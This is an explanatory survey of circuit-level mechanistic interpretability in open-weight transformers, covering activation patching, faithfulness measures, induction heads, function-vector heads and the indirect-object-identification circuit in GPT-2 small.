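# Circuit-level analysis of publicly released language and image transformers

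## Why trained transformers are poorly understood, and what a circuit explains

A transformer is a neural network that passes vectors of numbers through a stack of similar layers to produce predictions. Most large language models are transformers, as are many models that classify, describe or generate images. Developers have published the trained parameters (the weights) of many of them, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Circuit-level analysis uses those weights, and experiments on the running model, to work out which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour and how. It is the central activity of the field called mechanistic interpretability.

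Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its output for any input and print every intermediate number, but they lack a description short enough to reason with. This is because of how developers make these models. They choose an architecture, a body of data and an objective, which for a language model is usually to predict the next fragment of text. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average error. Nobody writes the rule by which the finished model will choose a verb or add two numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the capabilities as learned rather than designed. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing on the site Neuronpedia, compare the work to biology because the mechanisms emerge without anyone intending them, which makes studying them closer to natural science than to engineering.

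More testing of outputs does not establish how a model produces them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies subject-verb agreement using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which a model should prefer "have" to "has". The model could find the subject or copy the number of the nearest noun, and both rules give "have" because both nouns are plural. After "The athlete that the managers like", finding the subject gives "does", while copying the nearest noun gives "do". A model using either rule would get a perfect score on a benchmark made only of sentences like the first. Adding sentences like the second separates these two rules, but someone has to think of the wrong rule before knowing to add them, and other wrong rules will pass both kinds of sentence.

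Networks do differ in this way in practice. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared thousands of small networks on memory and decision tasks and found that networks with equal performance could have very different internal solutions. These were recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one step at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to transformers. But for transformers too, equal performance does not imply the same internal solution. This is also why Sharkey and colleagues tie understanding to prediction. Someone who understands a model can say what it will do on arbitrary inputs, including ones that nobody has tried.

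### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An image transformer cuts a picture into small square patches. Either way, the model turns each piece into a vector, adds information about its position, and from then on keeps one running vector per token or patch. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it and adds something to it:

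r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the residual stream at one position after layer i, a(i) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(i) is what its feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds. In most designs the MLP reads the stream after the heads have written to it. In some, both read r(i−1). The equation holds in either case.

*Attention heads* move information between positions, and nothing else in the network does. At each position a head computes a set of non-negative weights over the positions it may look at, which in a language model are the current and earlier ones. The weights sum to one. Writing A(t,s) for the weight that position t gives to position s, and x(s) for the vector the head reads there, its output is

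h(t) = Σ A(t,s) · W_OV · x(s), summed over s.

The matrix W_OV determines what an attention head copies, and the matrix W_QK determines where it copies from, so analysts can study the two separately. They have done a great deal of this work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. An *MLP neuron* is one of the entries between the two matrices, after the nonlinear function. When a neuron has activation 2, the layer adds twice that neuron's fixed output vector to the stream.

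After the last layer, a language model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and normalising them gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Most language-model experiments track this *logit difference*. Image models have different readouts, but the stack of layers beneath is much the same.

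In the first equation, each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is a sum, with one term for the input and one for every head and MLP. Apart from the final rescaling, the logit of "Rome" is a sum of contributions from these same terms, so an analyst can read off how much each component contributed directly. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) single out this property as what lets researchers look at one component without interpreting the whole network at once. However, these direct contributions leave out a component's effects on later components. A head in layer 3 may contribute nothing to the logits directly and still change what a head in layer 9 does.

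### Features, circuits and mechanisms

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural". A feature is often a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector lies along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property.

Many neurons seem not to represent a single feature. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers call neurons with several seemingly unrelated triggers *polysemantic*. The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap. This is geometrically possible because a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlaps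 cause little interference if few features are active at once. Researchers who accept the hypothesis commonly train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. Superposition remains a hypothesis, though, and in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who used to find the evidence for it convincing, argues that the field misread that evidence.

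A *circuit* is a small part of the network that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the terms in its computation (heads, neurons, embeddings) and whose edges are the connections through which one term feeds another. A circuit is then a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Other researchers use features as the nodes, and describing a behaviour with a circuit of 86 features is a different sort of claim from describing it with a circuit of 26 heads.

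A circuit locates the parts of a network involved in a behaviour, while a *mechanism* is an account of what each part computes and how the parts together produce the behaviour. For example, "These four heads matter for agreement" names part of a circuit, whereas "This head copies the subject's number to the end of the relative clause, and a later neuron raises the matching verb form" would be a mechanism. Unlike the list of heads, the mechanism can be used to predict what should happen on a sentence with two relative clauses. Sawant and Krejčí describe the work as a cycle of breaking the network into components, forming a hypothesis about what each one does, testing it by intervening, and starting again if it fails.

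It is still unclear where one circuit stops and the next begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field needs a clearer idea of what a network's units of computation are, and that the real source of the confusion is matters that look like implementation details. As a working convention, analysts fix a behaviour, a set of prompts, a type of node and a cut-off for how much a node must matter, then report the resulting circuit. Changing any of these four choices may change the circuit.

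### Ablation and activation patching

Given "The Colosseum is in", a competent language model puts a high probability on "Rome". Which of its parts are responsible?

The bluntest way to find out is *ablation*. We overwrite one component's activation with something uninformative, run the rest of the model as usual, and check whether "Rome" becomes less likely. Overwriting with zeros is simplest, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and instead replaced activations with their average over a reference set of prompts.

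Ablation has another weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain with this same prompt. The activations carry many pieces of information at once: the sentence is English, it states a fact about a location, the landmark is the Colosseum. If the model fails after an ablation, any of these could be the piece that went missing. *Activation patching* isolates one of them by means of a second prompt, in this case "The Louvre is in". The analyst

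1. runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one chosen activation, say the MLP output of layer 5 at the landmark's position, with the saved Louvre value;
3. records how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for every layer, position or head of interest.

Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt, and that patching the layer 5 MLP output lowers the Colosseum figure to +1. That is a change of 3 out of the 8 units between the two prompts, so the MLP output carries a substantial part of the information that distinguishes the landmarks. A component that responds only to the text being in English has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it does nothing. To find that component, the analyst would need a different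 second prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian version of the sentence.

The direction of copying also matters. Here, the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (*noising*) tests whether the component is necessary to keep the answer. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether the component is enough to restore it. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If a late component needs two earlier ones, A and B, noising either of them breaks the answer, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If A and B are redundant, noising one changes nothing because the other is enough on its own, while denoising either restores the answer. An analyst who runs only one kind of experiment can therefore miss part of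 a circuit.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the measure of success and the way the prompt is corrupted can also lead to different interpretations of the same model. A patching result is established only for the prompts in the experiment. It may well hold for other landmarks, but showing that requires testing more prompts.

Running the model once for every component gets expensive, so analysts often estimate the effects instead. If m is the measure of interest and a is an activation, the exact effect of a patch is the value of m with the patched activation minus its value without. The estimate multiplies the gradient of m with respect to a by the change in a:

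effect ≈ ∇m · (a_patched − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this figure for every component at once. Such estimates are called *attribution*. They assume that m changes roughly linearly with a, and Marks and colleagues found that the simple version underestimates the effect of some components near the input.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Patching yields a list of candidate parts. Whether they add up to an explanation is a further question, and analysts put two numbers on it. In the version that Marks and colleagues use, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and m(C) is the average score on the task when everything outside C has its activation replaced by an average. The empty circuit, ∅, is the model with every component replaced in this way. Then

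faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

*Completeness* applies the same formula to M∖C, the model without the circuit. A good circuit scores near 1 on the first measure because it can perform the task alone, and near 0 on completeness because the rest of the model cannot perform the task without it.

Suppose the whole model has an average logit difference of 4.0 in favour of the right answer, and the fully ablated model has 0.5. The circuit alone reaches 3.3, so its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If we ablate only the circuit, the model reaches 1.2, which gives 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. The circuit therefore accounts for most of the behaviour, and other components account for some of it. If the model had still reached 3.3 with the circuit ablated, faithfulness would be unchanged, but the rest of the network could evidently do the task as well as the circuit does. Measuring faithfulness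 alone would not reveal this. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference.

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how many parts the analyst includes in the circuit. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance when the nodes were sparse-autoencoder features plus the autoencoders' leftover errors. With ordinary neurons as nodes, about 1,500 were needed to explain half. (They left the earliest layers intact, because components there tend to respond to specific words.) They also annotated a circuit for agreement across a relative clause node by node. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the part of the computation that they could describe in detail accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. They had set the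 threshold for including nodes high to keep the number that a person must label manageable.

### How far understanding reaches in very small models

Large models are hard to explain partly because of their size, but even a network with a few hundred parameters can be hard to explain fully. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Each performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers believed that they more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but they had failed to fully understand the next largest to which they devoted substantial effort, which has 432.

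Their standard for explaining a model is unusually strict, because it requires deducing the model's accuracy from its weights, without running it on samples. Their smallest worked example is a recurrent network with 10 parameters that receives two numbers, x0 and x1, and must pick the smaller. The difference between its two logits has the form a0·x0 − a1·x1, with coefficients that vary between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the wedges, the coefficients differ in a way that always produces the right answer. The other two contain the line x0 = x1, and there the answer is right everywhere only if a0 and a1 are exactly equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048, so the model's dividing line is slightly tilted. The slivers between it and the true line take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

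A benchmark of a thousand random pairs would most likely show no errors. The analysis of the weights gives the error rate and shows, without anyone having to test those pairs, that the errors occur on pairs of nearly equal numbers, in a narrow band on one side of the line. Understanding the mechanism provides knowledge that a score cannot, and ARC's researchers could even use it to write by hand a set of ten weights that makes no errors.

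The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers partly explained how it works. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number up to the step before last, another tracks the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, and three more hold related quantities, including maxima that leave out one earlier input. Using this idea, the researchers built a larger network by hand that reaches 99%. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to explain this way, and the small errors in each approximation add up. The researchers could not use their partial explanation to estimate the model's accuracy well, and they would consider it a major research breakthrough to produce an estimate as good as random sampling gives for the same amount of computation.

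This bar is arguably too high, since explaining a third of the neurons would be enough for many purposes. The three models are also recurrent networks, although the collection includes transformers too. But even small transformers are not trivial to explain. In May 2026, Bau Lab held a public contest, *Count Unique Tokens*, to reverse-engineer a two-layer transformer with 9,600 parameters that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

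Language brings a further difficulty. In August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They analyzed about the simplest transformer that can model real text, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Because the model is so simple, an analyst can multiply the matrices along each path to get *virtual weights*. Each is a single number that gives the direct effect of one unit on another, such as the current token on a possible next token. To get interpretable units for the MLP, the researchers replaced it with a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP using sparse features, and tracked its errors. The expansion has about 331 million virtual weights, which one could hope to read like the lines of a program.

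A trained transformer's weights are hard to interpret partly because some of them are useless or harmful. When one language model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN", meaning its largest direct effect on any possible next token, favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight has no use, and whenever it affects the output it makes the prediction worse. Training leaves it there because the model's 4,096-token vocabulary gives nearly 17 million virtual weights, one for each pair of tokens, and they all share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Training cannot set that many weights independently, and an adjustment that improves one disturbs others. Turner, Wu and Batson call virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful in this way *interference weights*.

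To tell them from the useful ones, they measured each weight's *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For samples of weights, they also measured *helpfulness*, the amount by which the prediction error rises when they remove the weight. The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it. This makes it harder to read circuits from a model's weights, since a large weight between two parts doesn't prove that the connection does anything.

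Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's error by only 0.01 nats (the unit of its training loss, which had ended near 3.3), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, damaged the model badly. Nearly half of the sampled weights helped on average, though many only slightly, so Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that tens of millions of helpful weights remain to be explained in a one-layer model. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same network might look much sparser in better ones, which nobody has found yet. Meanwhile, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that should help with AI safety within about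 18 months.

### Open weights and full release

Turner, Wu and Batson had to search the training text to establish that "utions" never follows "IN". They could do so because they had trained the model themselves on a public corpus. Outsiders cannot run that check on most open-weight models. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights but not its training text, and many later releases also include little more than the final parameters and enough code to run them.

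A full release also includes the training data, the training code and, ideally, *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The research group EleutherAI released all of these for its Pythia models, which is one reason they appear so often in this literature.

Open weights are enough for ablation, patching, and measuring faithfulness and completeness, because these require only a model that runs. Researchers need the training data to check whether a model worked something out or had seen it before, or whether an odd connection is ever active on its training text. Checkpoints show when a mechanism formed and whether the behaviour it supposedly explains appeared at the same time. With both the training data and the training code, researchers can also retrain the model with one thing changed, which is the most direct test of an explanation of why the mechanism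 exists.

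## Induction heads: how a model continues a repeated sequence

The first page of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* mentions the Dursleys repeatedly. A language model may split "The Dursleys" into four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Predicting "urs" from "D" is hard the first time the name appears, but easy after that because the name is already in the text. The model needs to follow the rule "if the current token is A, and B came right after an earlier A, predict B". Researchers call the attention heads that carry out this rule *induction heads*. How these heads work is among the field's best-established results, but the heads explain less of what models do with a prompt than researchers once thought.

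### The two matrices that describe a head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the mechanism at Anthropic in very small transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs. A head stores four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, but these only ever act in two pairs, W_QK = W_Qᵀ · W_K and W_OV = W_O · W_V. The attention weights come from W_QK, by way of a score for each pair of positions:

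score(t,s) = x(t)ᵀ · W_QK · x(s).

Exponentiating the scores and normalising them over s gives the weights.

In a model with one layer, and leaving position aside, x(s) is just the embedding of the token at s. Each pair then expands into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U is the unembedding, the tables are

- query-key: W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_E, which gives how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token;
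- output-value: W_U · W_OV · W_E, which gives how much attending to an earlier token raises the logit of each possible next token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but one can search it for large entries, which reveals some odd errors. For example, if a head attends back to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the current token affects how much the head attends to "keep" but not what the head copies from it.

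A similar limit prevents a one-layer model from continuing arbitrary repeated sequences. At the second "D", the head should attend to "urs". But its attention score depends only on the tokens "D" and "urs", so it would be just as high if "urs" had followed some other token. The head could attend to the earlier "D" instead, but then it would copy "D". A one-layer model can learn from its training data which tokens plausibly follow "D", and copy one of those if it has already appeared. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads did a lot of this kind of copying. This strategy fails when A and B never appear together in the training data.

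A single layer could overcome this limit if it were very large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that does the same task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that one layer is not enough if its size grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

### How two heads do it

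With two layers, the model can first record at "urs" which token came before it.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from "urs" to the "D" just before it, and adds a vector to the residual stream at "urs" that amounts to "I follow D".
2. In the second layer, at the second "D", the induction head compares the current token with these marks. The mark at "urs" matches, so the head attends there.
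3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

The algebra is short. Write e(D) for the embedding of "D", and assume that the previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding token. After the first layer, the vector at "urs" is e(urs) + W_OV(prev) · e(D), so the induction head's score for that position is

e(D)ᵀ · W_QK · e(urs) + e(D)ᵀ · W_QK · W_OV(prev) · e(D).

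A one-layer model has only the first term. The second term compares the current token with the token before "urs" and is large whenever the two match, whatever they are. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition* because the output of one head enters the key of another. When nothing matches, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds very little.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested this account in three ways. First, it gave a two-layer model random tokens, repeated three times, so that statistics about which token usually follows which were no help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, it measured the products of the weight matrices and found that only one first-layer head fed substantially into the keys of second-layer heads. Third, it checked the eigenvalues of the heads' matching and copying matrices. If a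 matrix matches or copies tokens, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, since each token (or group of similar tokens) then raises its own score. This held for both matrices in all the induction heads. The researchers had picked out these heads partly because the matching product was large, but a large product can have negative eigenvalues, so that choice did not guarantee the result.

Anthropic's researchers later saw evidence that some heads in GPT-2 produce the same behaviour by a different mechanism, which uses token positions. An earlier head attends from the second "D" to the first and copies the first one's position. A later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Seeing a head continue a repeated sequence therefore does not show which of the two mechanisms it uses.

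### The claim about in-context learning

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most of it, even in large models. They suggested that heads in large models could work more loosely, matching something *similar* to A and predicting something similar to B.

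They studied 34 models, from one-layer networks to one with 13 billion parameters. Since they could not read the weights of models with MLPs in the same way, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the *token-loss difference*.

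Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was big enough to show up as a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later studied theoretically why the heads take a while to appear. They found that, in a simplified task and architecture, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

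Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because a third change causes both. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the model might first learn to combine layers at this point, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. So they also changed the architecture to let each head mix the current token's key with the previous token's key, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This shows that the induction mechanism is enough to produce the jump, though a large model could still be using other mechanisms too.

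The researchers' best evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Ablations also had a clear effect in small models with MLPs, but the researchers considered them only suggestive about whether induction heads accounted for most of it. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, so their evidence there was the timing, from about 15 snapshots per model, and some striking examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding word when a sentence was repeated in another language. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up labelling task. Both heads also met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. The researchers described their evidence on large models as correlational and the case as not conclusive.

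Later ablations on larger models support the narrower claim about copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic token sequences when the researchers zeroed their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

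### Function vector heads

"In-context learning" usually means *few-shot* learning, where the model infers a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, the model should answer "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt to copy. A low loss at the 500th token doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at this.

Researchers had already found another candidate mechanism for few-shot tasks. Some heads produce a *function vector* (FV), a compact representation of the task, and adding this vector to a model's activations can make it do the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 open-weight models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. To score a head as an FV head, they

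1. averaged its output over correct prompts for a task, each with ten examples;
2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task;
3. put the average output back in, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

They then took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two sets did not overlap, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models a typical FV head was around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

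This correlation had confounded earlier ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top induction heads with averages, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they did the same to random heads. But when they spared the top 2% of FV heads, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

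The result was reversed for token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating FV heads, although this gap shrank as model size increased. So Olsson and colleagues were right that induction heads matter for the quantity they measured, but they went too far in treating it as a stand-in for few-shot learning and in extending their conclusion from small models to large ones.

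An FV also needs other components to act on it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B on abstract rules such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Adding the FV to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 0.5%. Ablating nine later heads that read out the answer reduced accuracy from 86% to 13%. The experimenters added the vector at 25 times its extracted size, so the result shows that it can trigger the rule, but not how much the model relies on it at its normal strength.

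### Whether induction heads come first

Even if induction heads do little for few-shot tasks in a finished model, they might be a necessary step in training. Yin and Steinhardt used the Pythia models' training checkpoints to track when each type of head appeared. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at about step 16,000. Many eventual FV heads started out with high induction scores, which then fell as their FV scores rose. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction helps a model learn the FV mechanism, but some FV heads never had a high induction score, and the order of these changes is weak evidence that one caused the other.

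Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested what happens when training rewards induction much less. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but for one they left out the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching token. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the altered one with 13.3%. A control model that lost the same amount of signal at random positions reached 93.5%, so the reduced signal alone does not explain the difference.

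The altered model could still do few-shot tasks of the "Cairo" kind. It averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's success came from copying an answer that happened to appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered one scored 22.1%. The altered model also developed FV heads without a sudden jump in induction.

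This is fairly strong evidence against the stepping-stone idea, at least in its strict form, but it is not decisive. The altered model still had some weak induction heads, including one with a high score, and both models did poorly on many of the tasks. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, although two more pairs of runs and a pair of larger, 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

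### What the newer models add

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how its developers built it. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models in the 3-billion-parameter class on the same 100 billion tokens. One was ordinary, one started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, as Yin and Steinhardt had found, FV heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for token-loss difference. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one on both measures. In these two models, induction heads also mattered more than FV heads for predicting tokens late in a long text.

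In some few-shot tasks, the answer is in the prompt. For example, each sentence in the prompt might be followed by an arbitrary label, "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. The model has to find an earlier sentence of the same class as the new one and copy its label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found a mechanism much like the original two-head one. In Qwen, about 20 middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the label after it. About 90 later heads then compare the class of the new sentence with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao describe the later heads as, in effect, "induction heads keyed on a class". This is close to the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed, although it involves many heads, and no single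 one is necessary.

The evidence for this circuit is causal. When Gao and Gao changed the class of an example sentence in Qwen, the correct label's log-probability margin fell by 1.80 nats. Copying the outputs of 20 of the later heads from the changed prompt into the original one reproduced 1.08 nats of that fall. In a faithfulness test, they kept the late MLPs and 79 of the model's 1,152 heads at the final position, and replaced the output of every other head there. About 60% of the margin remained. They left all earlier positions intact, so this test doesn't cover how the model writes the marks that it reads at the final position.

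The usual test for induction heads scores heads on repeated sequences. In Llama, ablating the 16 heads that this test picked out *raised* the margin by about a nat, because these heads were keeping the readers' attention away from the labels. At least in that model, a high induction score was a poor guide to which heads do the copying in a few-shot prompt.

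## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call this task *indirect object identification* (IOI). Wang and colleagues chose it because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one left. They traced this procedure in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, including a few induction heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the literature and uses these heads to check whether automated methods find the right components.

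The prompts came from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each template had two versions, one with the indirect object's name first (as above) and one with the subject's name first. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This measure ignores every word except the two names. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, since words like "the" can also follow "to".

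Other researchers have reported lower scores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of 79.7%, perhaps because it is harder for the right name to be the model's top choice than to beat one other name. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the model ranked the right name higher on only 57% of the paper's prompts. That is hard to reconcile with 99.3%, unless the model is very sensitive to how the prompts are written.

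### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets the change spread through the rest of the network. If the answer changes, the head may have affected the logits directly, or it may have affected a later head that did. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to test one connection at a time, from a sender (one head) to a receiver (the final logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head). It takes four forward passes:

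1. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Run a second prompt, in which three unrelated names replace the original ones so that none repeats, and save its activations too.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver would now get as its input.
4. Run the original prompt again, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

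The third pass holds the other heads fixed, so the change can't reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLPs, which the procedure recomputes. If the logit difference falls a lot, the connection matters.

### How the circuit finds "Mary"

Researchers number heads by layer and position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. The 26 heads fall into seven classes.

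| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record where it was |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark "went" as the word that follows "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", which also reveals where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the final "to" and steer later heads away from "John" |
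| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They used path patching from each head to the logits to identify the three name movers, which put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they passed the vectors of many names through each head's output-value matrix and then through the unembedding. The input name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

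The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they found the four S-inhibition heads ("S" is for subject). When they patched all four heads' connections to the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so other heads must have already written information about the first "John" at that position. The researchers found these heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads, by patching into the S-inhibition heads' values.

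The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one signal or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31 · p + 0.99 · t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it points to Mary's place. The token signal t is 1 for the original name, −1 for "Mary" and 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing only the position signal should give −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99, so the model scored "John" above "Mary" even though the token signal still marked the correct name to avoid. The heads mainly pass along a pointer to a place in the text. This is an unexpected use of induction heads, which usually predict the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce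 the pointer.

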